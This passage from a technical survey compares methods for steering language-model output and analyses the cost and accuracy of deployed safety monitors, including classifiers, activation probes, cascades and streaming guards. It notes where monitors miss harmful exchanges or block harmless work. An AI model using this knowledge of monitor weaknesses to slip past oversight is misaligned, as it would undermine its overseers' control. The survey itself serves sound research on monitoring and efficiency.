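1. GPT-2 Large, with its weights frozen, reads part of a training text and proposes its 70 to 110 most probable next tokens.
2. A discriminator based on GPT-2 Small scores the text with each of these candidates added.
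3. The program converts the scores into two sets of weights, s for candidates that fit the attribute and s′ for those that don't.
4. It adjusts the vectors to make the fitting candidates more likely and the others less likely.

For each position in the text, the loss is

−Σ s(c) log p(c) − Σ s′(c) log(1 − p(c)),

where c runs over the candidates and p(c) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to c with the vectors in place. The second sum is called unlikelihood training. It matters most when the prompt is hostile. Without it, DisCup turned 49.9% of negative prompts positive, and with it 65.0%.

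Zhang and Song also trained such vectors the more obvious way, by making GPT-2 imitate positive film reviews, and 70% of the resulting texts contained words such as "movie" or "director", whatever the prompt was about. With DisCup, the share was about 3%. DisCup takes its candidate words from GPT-2 itself, so training adjusts the vectors to favor some words over others that also suit the context.

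DisCup did better than DExperts with large experts on most measures. DisCup took 1.2 times as long as the base model, and DExperts took 3.3 times as long. DisCup turned 65.0% of negative prompts positive, against 36.4% for DExperts, and 68.8% of positive prompts negative, against 64.0%. DExperts did better only at turning neutral prompts negative, with 96.2% against 93.6%. Five people who rated 80 texts gave DisCup 7.8 out of 10 for matching the sentiment and DExperts 5.8.

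For toxicity, Zhang and Song report the average score over all texts rather than the average maximum, so their results can't be compared with the 0.314 or 0.201 above. DisCup scores 0.064, DExperts 0.086 and GeDi 0.091. The comparison doesn't include unsteered GPT-2, so it is unknown how much each method reduces toxicity.

The fluency comparison favours DisCup because it samples from only the top 10 candidates, while the DExperts texts come from the 2021 release and draw on a wider range. On neutral prompts, DisCup's perplexity was 48 with 10 candidates, 77 with 30 and 93 with 50. DExperts' perplexity was 61 on the full sentiment test. Sampling more widely would probably make DisCup the less fluent of the two, but it would weaken control only slightly. The share of neutral prompts continued positively fell from 95.0% with 10 candidates to 92.7% with 50.

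### LM-Steer against DExperts

LM-Steer, which adds one small matrix multiplication per token, may not reduce toxicity more than DExperts, despite its better published score. Han and colleagues report an average maximum toxicity of 0.249 for LM-Steer on GPT-2 Large, against 0.314 for DExperts with large experts. But their DExperts row, including perplexity and diversity, is identical to the one from 2021. Under the 2023 API, the DExperts texts scored 0.201, which is better than LM-Steer's score.

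It is unclear which version of the API scored LM-Steer, but another score in the same paper suggests it was the newer one. Unsteered GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, is listed at 0.364, which is close to the 0.384 for GPT-2 in 2023 and far from the older 0.527. If LM-Steer's own baseline was also around 0.384, it would have reduced toxicity by 35%, compared with 48% for DExperts. Dividing by the copied 0.527 instead makes LM-Steer look better, with a reduction of 53% compared with 40% for DExperts.

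LM-Steer's scores on a separate set of development prompts point the other way. It scored 0.370 at the strength used in the main test and 0.542 at a fifth of that strength. These look more like scores from the older API, though the development prompts may be harder. So we can't conclude from the 0.249 that LM-Steer beats DExperts, or from the 0.201 that the reverse is true. Rescoring both sets of texts on the same day would settle the comparison.

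Human judges didn't settle it. Four students compared 50 pairs of texts from LM-Steer and DExperts:

| Question | LM-Steer better | Tie | DExperts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 24.0% | 56.5% | 19.5% |
| More fluent | 25.0% | 52.0% | 23.0% |
| More on topic | 32.0% | 56.5% | 11.5% |

If every student judged every pair, the toxicity row represents 48 judgments against 39. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The students also found LM-Steer less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 by only 24.5% to 19.0%, so this test is too weak to distinguish between good detoxification methods. The evidence that LM-Steer stays on topic better is much more convincing.

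Sentiment gives a more reliable comparison because the classifier doesn't change. LM-Steer is somewhat better at turning negative prompts positive (41.2% against 36.4%), but DExperts is much better at turning positive prompts negative (64.0% against 45.2%), and even its small experts reach 54.8%. DExperts also does better on neutral prompts, whether steering toward positive or negative text.

A simpler baseline in the same paper helps to explain why toxicity is easier to control. It learns one fixed bonus or penalty for each word, regardless of context. This "soft blacklist" scored 0.270 on toxicity, nearly as good as LM-Steer's 0.249. It was far behind on sentiment, turning 25.6% of negative prompts positive and 26.3% of positive prompts negative. Avoiding toxicity in a short continuation therefore seems to depend mostly on word choice, as TRACE's results also suggested.

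### Sentiment control and computation together

The sentiment test allows a rough comparison across papers. The table uses each method's highest published score on GPT-2 Large in each direction.

| Method | FLOPs per generated token | Negative prompts turned positive | Positive prompts turned negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark (retrained) | 1.0× | 46.6% | 72.5% |
| DisCup | about 1.0× | 65.0% | 68.8% |
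| LM-Steer | 1.002× | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| DExperts, small experts | 1.24× | 31.6% | 54.8% |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 26.8% | 60.4% |
| DExperts, large experts | 3.0× | 36.4% | 64.0% |
| RAD, 20 candidates | 3.4× | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| RAD, 50 candidates | 7.0× | 63.6% | 71.3% |
| PPLM, 10 updates | 32× | 8.7% | 10.3% |

Across methods, the amount of computation has almost no relation to how well a method controls text. Within a single method, larger experts and more candidates both improve control. DisCup does about as well as RAD with 50 candidates while using a seventh of the FLOPs, and a retrained model is competitive with both.

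However, the methods' training data differ widely. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's reward model on millions of product and film reviews, while DExperts learned from fewer than 10,000 film reviews. Quark was trained against the classifier that produces these scores, and RAD's reward model learned partly from the dataset used to train that classifier. Some of the top methods' lead may come from these training differences rather than from how they steer.

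### Written prompts on instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 can't follow instructions reliably, so prompting became a serious alternative only with models trained to follow them. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared prompts with four decoding methods on models of 7 billion parameters. The methods were FUDGE, DExperts, Air-Decoding (a variant of DExperts) and NeuroLogic, which writes out a likely continuation for every candidate token before scoring it. The prompts were very plain, such as a request to continue the text and make the output nontoxic.

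Three people rated each text from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for Mistral 7B, using the instruction-tuned version wherever the study tested it. For toxicity and sentiment, the DExperts and unsteered scores come from the version without instruction tuning.

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.44 |
| Prompt without examples | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.53 |
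| Prompt with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.55 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 7.03 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 6.97 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.84 |
| Unsteered | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 | 6.76 |

The plain prompt did better than every decoding method on all four attributes and was about as good as the human writer. Prompts also did better than the decoding methods on Falcon 7B and MPT 7B. The human writer was one of the researchers, so the human scores are only a rough standard.

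Some of the gap may come from how the study set up the decoding methods. Ashok and Póczos trained the classifiers on labels from GPT-3.5 and chose each method's settings by reading five outputs on the sentiment task. A developer who cared about one attribute would tune more carefully. But they did not tune the prompts at all, and the gap appeared for attributes as different as excitement and toxicity, so better settings would have to close it across a range of attributes.

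The difference in running time was even larger on a task that asked for ironic two-sentence stories. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five of them on a machine with four older GPUs, and NeuroLogic hadn't finished one after 24 hours. Ashok and Póczos gave up on both. They don't report times for the other tasks, so the study shows which method gives better text but not how much slower the decoding methods usually are. A short, cached prompt adds so little time, though, that prompting is almost certainly faster here as well as better.

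### Steering vectors against prompts

*AxBench* (2025) makes the same comparison for steering vectors, testing whether a method can get Gemma 2 models to work a chosen concept into their answers while still following the user's instructions. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning and then steering vectors. Vectors taken from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal states into separate features, weren't competitive.

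A follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trained its interventions on pairs of better and worse answers. This substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it. The trained interventions had an advantage in suppressing concepts, because they kept working despite user prompts designed to override the developer's instructions.

*Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) compares a fixed vector with optimizing the model's hidden states separately for each question, which takes much more computation. It computes the vector in advance, as the average difference between hidden states from successful and unsuccessful answers. During generation, it shifts the model's hidden state along that vector when the state drifts away from the successful ones. On two sets of mathematics problems, this ran two to five times as fast as the methods that optimize per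 question, while matching or beating ordinary step-by-step answers. Like DisCup, it does the heavy computation once, but solving mathematics problems is a different goal from controlling style, so the result is little evidence of how well it would control sentiment or toxicity.

### Token statistics instead of a trained helper

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, a method that goes further than LM-Steer by training nothing. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in text with an attribute and in text without it. A token's score is the difference in its log-odds between the two, divided by an estimate of that difference's standard error so that rare tokens don't get extreme scores. In a collection of requests between Wikipedia editors, "Thanks" scores 11.9 for politeness and "why" 10.1 for impoliteness.

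At each step, SWAI takes the base model's top 100 candidates and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest attribute scores. This makes each of them about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other 50. For a Llama 3 model, the table of scores takes about half a megabyte per attribute at 32 bits per score. SWAI needs no extra forward passes, so the overhead should be tiny, though An and colleagues don't give timings.

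GPT-4o judged whether the text from Llama 3.1 8B had the intended attribute:

| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Politeness, accuracy | Toxicity, accuracy | Toxicity, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% | 0.010 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% | 0.461 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% | 0.585 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% | 0.552 |

(F1 combines how many of the texts labelled with an attribute were correct and how many of the intended ones were found. The study doesn't name the model for the toxicity test.)

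Prompting does badly in the study by An and colleagues and very well in the one by Ashok and Póczos, but the results don't conflict. An and colleagues used Llama models without instruction tuning, which makes prompting a weak baseline. Their toxicity test also required the model to write both toxic and non-toxic text on request. The prompted model almost never wrote toxic text, which a developer who wants to prevent toxicity would hardly count as a failure.

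SWAI's lead over DExperts is also smaller than it looks. On toxicity, DExperts has the higher F1 because it produced 58% of the intended results, compared with 38% for SWAI. On politeness, SWAI is more accurate, but its perplexity is 25.9, compared with 15.6 for DExperts.

The DExperts result on reading level is hard to interpret because its agreement with the intended labels, corrected for chance, is exactly zero on both Llama models. This would happen if the judge gave every text the same label, or if every text had the same target. On the first two tests, the accuracies for GeDi and DExperts fit a sample of 77 texts and those for prompting fit 97, while SWAI's fit neither, so the methods were probably not tested on the same texts.

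SWAI's reading-level result is still good evidence that the method works by itself. Three human readers identified the intended level in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts, where guessing would give 33%. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy for each level fell by 28 to 46 points, so the control depends on the word statistics.

### Harder attributes and hostile prompts

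Like TRACE's word weights, SWAI's token scores ignore context. In its toxicity table, the 50 tokens most associated with toxic text include "her", "black" and "women", alongside the expected insults. The word "women" gets the same score in an attack on women as in a sentence about women's football, so using these scores to steer away from toxicity may also steer the model away from writing about women. A helper model that uses the context can in principle do better, although one trained on biased labels may learn the same associations.

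LM-Steer can take some context into account, but Han and colleagues expect it to work less well for attributes that go beyond wording, such as sentence structure or a persuasive argument. Heavier methods have not been shown to handle these well either. The decoding methods were too slow to test on the ironic stories, where the human writer scored 7.91 for irony, the plain prompt 7.65 and unsteered text 6.92.

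Exact counts are difficult for all the methods. When asked for exactly five words on the toxicity prompts, the prompted Mistral model produced them 12% of the time and NeuroLogic 3%. Neither ever produced exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic wrote exactly two sentences 100% of the time, compared with 92% for prompting, so looking ahead can help when the program can check the condition itself.

There is very little evidence on controlling several attributes at once. Han and colleagues added LM-Steer's sentiment and toxicity matrices together and could control both attributes, but the two interfered, partly because negative text tends to be more toxic. Liu and colleagues note that their formula accepts several pairs of experts, but they didn't test this. Each extra pair would add two more models to run, whereas LM-Steer's matrices can be summed into one. Light methods therefore save the most computation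 when controlling several attributes, but nobody has compared them with heavy methods on this task.

The methods differ more clearly when the prompt has the opposite sentiment to the target. The soft blacklist and the anti-expert-only version of DExperts both do reasonably well on toxicity but fail on these prompts. LM-Steer also has trouble with strong instructions. Han and colleagues gave GPT-J ten requests for reviews that mention flaws but stay admiring overall, and 94.0% of the results were positive. Steering towards negative sentiment lowered that only to 82.8%. Among the light methods, only DisCup handles opposite-sentiment prompts about as well as any method on GPT-2, but its published tests cover only outputs of up to 20 tokens and one attribute at a time.

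### Comparisons at equal cost

These studies compare methods using the amount of computation each normally needs, rather than giving them all the same amount. This puts a light method at a disadvantage if it could use the leftover computation to try again.

On negative prompts, 41.2% of LM-Steer's continuations are positive. If a program generated two continuations per prompt and kept the more positive one, at least one would be positive in 1 − 0.588² = 65% of cases, provided the two were independent. That would match RAD with 50 candidates at about 2× the FLOPs instead of 7×, plus one run of a small classifier on each finished text. Generating both in one batch would add little latency for a single user.

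The real figure would be lower than 65%, because some prompts are harder than others and the second attempt often fails where the first did. Ashok and Póczos tried something similar, using a search procedure to generate varied candidates from an unsteered model and keeping the one their classifier scored highest. On Mistral without instruction tuning, this raised the rating for positive sentiment from 7.26 to 7.41, compared with 7.63 for FUDGE. Nobody seems to have tested sampling a few times from a lightly steered model and choosing the best output.

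## Costs in deployed systems

An operator can use a discriminator for monitoring instead of steering. The discriminator scores the text as the model generates it, so the operator can stop the answer or send the request to another model. The overhead figures below from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team are all for monitoring.

Monitoring takes less computation than RAD because a monitor scores only one text at each step, while RAD scores 20 candidates. If GPT-2 Small only monitored GPT-2 Large, the two models together would use 1.12× the FLOPs of GPT-2 Large alone, instead of 3.4×. A monitor can also run slightly behind the base model, so the user doesn't have to wait for it at every token.

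### Token-level steering in production

Serving software supports steering through an interface called a logits processor, which lets developers supply code that edits the logits before the software draws a token. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* and NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* document how to add this code. Some uses, such as blocking every token that would break a required format, need no discriminator, so the interface's existence doesn't show that anyone runs expert or reward models through it for paying users.

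Anthropic's published monitoring system doesn't steer the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) lists feeding classifier scores into the sampling process as future work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that some safeguards in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 modified the model without notifying the user, and that Anthropic soon moved the ones for AI research queries to a classifier. "Modifying the model" could mean steering, an added prompt or different weights, so this isn't a documented case of token-level steering.

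### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that blocks detailed help with making weapons such as chemical agents. One classifier reads the user's input, and another scores the output at every token. If either classifier's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. In the version meant for deployment, both classifiers are fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, guarding the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

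In automated tests, Sonnet with classifiers blocked 95% of attempts to get forbidden content, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and inference compute by 23.7%. The refusal estimate comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and sampling error alone could shift it by nearly 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

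The 23.7% is a ratio of prices, not of FLOPs or time. Sharma and colleagues applied Anthropic's price list to 1,000 sampled exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens. At Sonnet's prices, the base model cost about 6.7 cents per exchange. The classifiers processed all 19,930 tokens at Haiku's input price and generated almost none, which added 1.6 cents, or about 24% of the base model's cost.

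The percentage depends heavily on the traffic. For a 500-token question and a 600-token answer, the same prices give an overhead of about 8%, because writing the answer with the base model costs more than reading it with the classifiers. The estimate also assumes that the output classifier runs once on the finished answer, but the real one runs during generation. Sharma and colleagues don't report how much longer users wait.

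### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the system. The first re-creates the earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers. The second uses a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It is more accurate but needs 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model must now process the output too. The third puts a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and the fourth replaces that smaller classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the base model's activations.

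| System | Compute overhead, first system = 100 | Production queries refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The last change cut compute by a factor of eight but raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. It is unclear whether it also improved accuracy. The final rate of 5.1 failures per million queries is based on a single failure in 198,000 queries. At the previous system's rate, there would have been about 1.7 failures, so chance could easily explain the difference.

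Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the table fairly well, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. But the 23.7% was relative to Sonnet, which is cheaper to run than Opus, so the same classifiers would add a smaller percentage to Opus.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The fall is 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it. It includes any queries that the system would have correctly refused, so the rate of wrong refusals should be somewhat lower.

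### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on the exchanges that look suspicious. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. In their second, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%. The table gives the compute for a million exchanges, in units of one run of the large classifier.

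| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on everything | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Small classifier first | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Probe first | almost none | 55,000 | 55,000 |

The small classifier accounts for 77% of the first cascade's total compute, so making the large one more efficient would have helped little. Removing the small classifier's compute and halving the escalations reduces the total by a factor of 7.9, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

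The arithmetic fits less well for the change from a single exchange classifier to the first cascade. It predicts that cost falls by a factor of 2.3, but the reported factor is 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of three of this to an updated large classifier and software improvements, which leaves only 1.8 for the cascade itself.

A cascade also lets the first stage raise many false alarms without annoying users. The probe escalates 55,000 of the million exchanges. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the final system would refuse 500 of them, so the second stage clears more than 99%. If the probe refused requests by itself at the same threshold, users would see 110 times as many refusals.

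An exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so a cascade that catches 95% of harmful exchanges at each stage catches only about 90% overall. The saving also depends on who uses the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their other classifiers did. If the first stage escalated 30% of a research company's exchanges, the second stage would use 300,000 units instead of 55,000.

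### Why probes are so cheap

A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch. A probe starts from the hidden states that the base model has already computed, as DIRECTOR's classifier head does, but it produces one score instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. In its simplest form, it computes

σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, σ is the sigmoid function, and w and b are learned. Cunningham and colleagues join the hidden states from every layer into one long list. For their example of a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers of width 4,096, this takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

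The probe could increase time by a larger percentage than it increases FLOPs. If a program launched a separate kernel for each of the 46 layers, at 5 microseconds each, the probe would add 0.23 milliseconds per token. Reading a 27-billion-parameter model's weights on an H100 takes about 16 milliseconds, so the probe would add only 1.4% to that time. Combining the layers first would remove nearly all of this overhead.

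On a fixed set of about 7,000 test exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. With selective escalation, the pair outperformed the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of its compute. The saving is smaller in production, where escalating 5.5% of traffic takes about 18 times less compute than running the large classifier on everything.

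Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that using a comparable language model to monitor every exchange could double the total cost, and estimate that a probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper. The tests covered the user's input but not the model's answer.

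| Classifier | Weighted error | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 2.21% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 3.71% | 0.7% | 25.5% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 11.4% |

(The weighted error also includes missed attacks. It gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.)

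The selected probe uses attention to weight tokens by importance, averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest average. It has less than half the simple probe's error and takes practically the same compute to run. The extra compute goes mainly into finding a good design and training it. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points, and training on very long inputs took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. They avoided training on long inputs by choosing a design that worked on them after training only on short ones.

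By itself, the selected probe would flag about one in 140 ordinary coding requests, which is probably too many for a system that refuses every flagged request. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade that accepts the probe's confident decisions and sends the uncertain cases to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

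For the most accurate setting, the main text reports that 8% of cases are sent to Flash, but an appendix reports about 3%. By the cascade formula, sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and sending 3% about a thirty-third. A cost of one-fiftieth would require sending about 2%, so the one-fiftieth figure probably belongs to a different setting that saves more but is slightly less accurate. Any of these would be a large saving. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't give the overhead or refusal rate on live traffic.

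### Token-by-token guard models

Developers who can't read the base model's activations can run a separate guard model instead. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) describes one that comes in three sizes, each in two versions. The first version classifies a complete answer. The streaming version adds small classification heads to the guard's last layer and labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe as the answer is generated.

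The F1 scores below are averages over seven English test sets of model answers. The FLOP ratios are calculated from the parameter counts, for a streaming guard that processes every token once.

| Guard size | F1, complete answer | F1, streaming | FLOPs beside an 8-billion base model | FLOPs beside a 70-billion base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 1.08× | 1.01× |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 1.5× | 1.06× |
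| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 2.0× | 1.11× |

Streaming lowers accuracy by two to three points here because the guard has to judge an unfinished text. Size makes little difference. The largest streaming guard scores slightly below the middle one and only two points above the smallest, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. For English answers, the smallest guard seems to offer the best balance of accuracy and size, although it falls further behind in other languages.

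Zhao and colleagues also compared the running times of the two versions, giving the complete-answer version the whole text so far after every 32 tokens. The streaming version's time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the complete-answer version's grew much faster. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, resubmitting the text means reading 16,896 tokens in total, 16.5 times the answer's length. Caching the earlier text could avoid most of this rereading, so the test partly measures an inefficient way of running the complete-answer version.

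A streaming guard also has a new chance to raise a false alarm at every token. *NExT-Guard*, a 2026 paper on streaming guards, counts an answer as unsafe if a guard triggers at any point. If errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 0.05% of 600-token answers would allow only about one false alarm per 1.2 million tokens. Errors on neighbouring tokens are related, so the real requirement is looser, but the outcome still can't depend on a single token. Zhao and colleagues require two suspicious tokens in a row, and Cunningham and colleagues smooth the probe's scores over time.

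Monitoring can also trigger a correction. Zhao and colleagues used their 4-billion-parameter streaming guard with CARE, a method that holds back up to 40 tokens, deletes unsafe text and has the model try again. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or about a third of a second at 5 milliseconds per token. The test prompts appear to have been mostly harmful, so ordinary users should wait less. But the extra-token count leaves out the guard's own computation. The guard is as large as the base model and roughly doubles the FLOPs for every answer.

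### Sending requests to another model

A classifier can also change which model answers a query. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

Fable 5 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If 5% of work moved to a model at half the price, the total bill would fall by 2.5%. That is more than the 1% overhead Anthropic reports for its classifiers on Opus 4.0, so monitoring could in principle save money. The actual saving is probably smaller, because one flagged query doesn't move a whole session and the second model has to process the conversation again.

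Overhead measured in FLOPs doesn't include the effect on people whose harmless requests trigger a safeguard and get a weaker model's answer. Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research because the safeguards block so many relevant queries. When it redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, Anthropic also said that harmless requests would trigger the classifier more often during routine coding and debugging.

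### Different requests in one batch

A server that steers must also handle batches in which users want different attributes or none. vLLM gives a logits processor one table for the whole batch, with a row of logits for each text. The rows change order at every step, so the code has to track which settings belong to which row. An example repetition-penalty processor for vLLM shows that this is practical by running the same prompt twice in one batch with the penalty on for only one copy.

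Stored adjustments work well when a batch mixes requests for different attributes, since SWAI's token scores and steering vectors can differ from row to row. Helper models are harder to share. If each of four attributes needs a pair of experts, the system must keep eight helper models in memory, and each pair serves only part of the batch.

A helper model can also slow down requests that don't use it. Suppose a server takes 15 milliseconds per step to process a batch of 32 requests, and one of them uses a reward model that needs another 4 milliseconds. If the software finishes the whole batch before starting the next step, each step takes 19 milliseconds for all 32 requests, which is 27% longer. An operator could put steered requests on separate machines, but the batches would be smaller, so each read of the weights would serve fewer requests.

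A guard model running on the same card as the main model also shares its memory. A 4-billion-parameter guard based on Qwen3 takes 8 GB for its weights and about 1.2 GB of cache per 8,192-token text, slightly more than Mistral-7B's cache for the same text. Running this guard beside Mistral-7B on an 80 GB card would reduce the number of such texts that fit in memory at once from about 60 to about 25. With a probe instead, about 60 would still fit, because it stores only a few running totals for each text.

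### Serving many adapters

Merging a separate adapter for each of 32 attributes into a 7-billion-parameter model would require 32 copies of the model. Together they would take up 448 GB, nearly the memory of six H100s. Unmerged adapters avoid this by sharing one copy of the model.

A rank-8 adapter on two matrices in every layer of this model takes up 8.4 MB at 16 bits. If 32 requests in a batch each use a different adapter, the chip reads 268 MB of adapter weights per step. This takes about 0.08 milliseconds, or 2% of the time needed to read the base model's weights. At rank 64, the share rises to 15%.

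The number of kernels affects latency more than the number of bytes. Launching the kernels for one such adapter takes about 0.64 milliseconds per step, so running 32 adapters one after another would take about 20 milliseconds, nearly five times as long as reading the base model. The server therefore needs a kernel that handles a layer's adapters together, which would cut the launch time back to about 0.64 milliseconds. These figures are calculated, and a real server would also spend time moving rarely used adapters in and out of GPU memory.

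### Steering that switches off speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces several rows of logits per step for each text, one for each drafted token. A fixed list of word bonuses can be added to every row. A method that depends on the text so far is more complicated to apply, because each row depends on earlier drafted tokens that the base model may reject. GeDi, for example, would have to update its running probabilities for every drafted token and undo the changes if the base model rejected one.

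Some steering code doesn't support speculative decoding. The repetition processor for vLLM, for example, won't start when it is on. A processor whose own overhead is only 2% could therefore as much as double latency, because the server would lose the speedup from speculative decoding. Monitoring doesn't have this problem, since the classifier can run after the base model has accepted the tokens.

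### Steering through a commercial interface

Customers who reach a model through a company's API can't install a logits processor. If the API returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens, they can still combine these with a helper model on their own computer, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-3 Ada. But they then have to choose each token and send the text back to get the next one. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes 200 requests and about 220,000 input tokens, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary request. At 50 milliseconds per request, network delay alone adds about 10 seconds. Discounts for repeated input may lower the bill, but they don't remove this delay.

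Some interfaces accept a fixed list of bonuses and penalties for individual tokens. This is enough to implement a soft blacklist like Han and colleagues', which is mainly useful against toxicity. If the interface returns only text, the customer can still write a better prompt, run a guard model on the output, or request several answers and keep the best.
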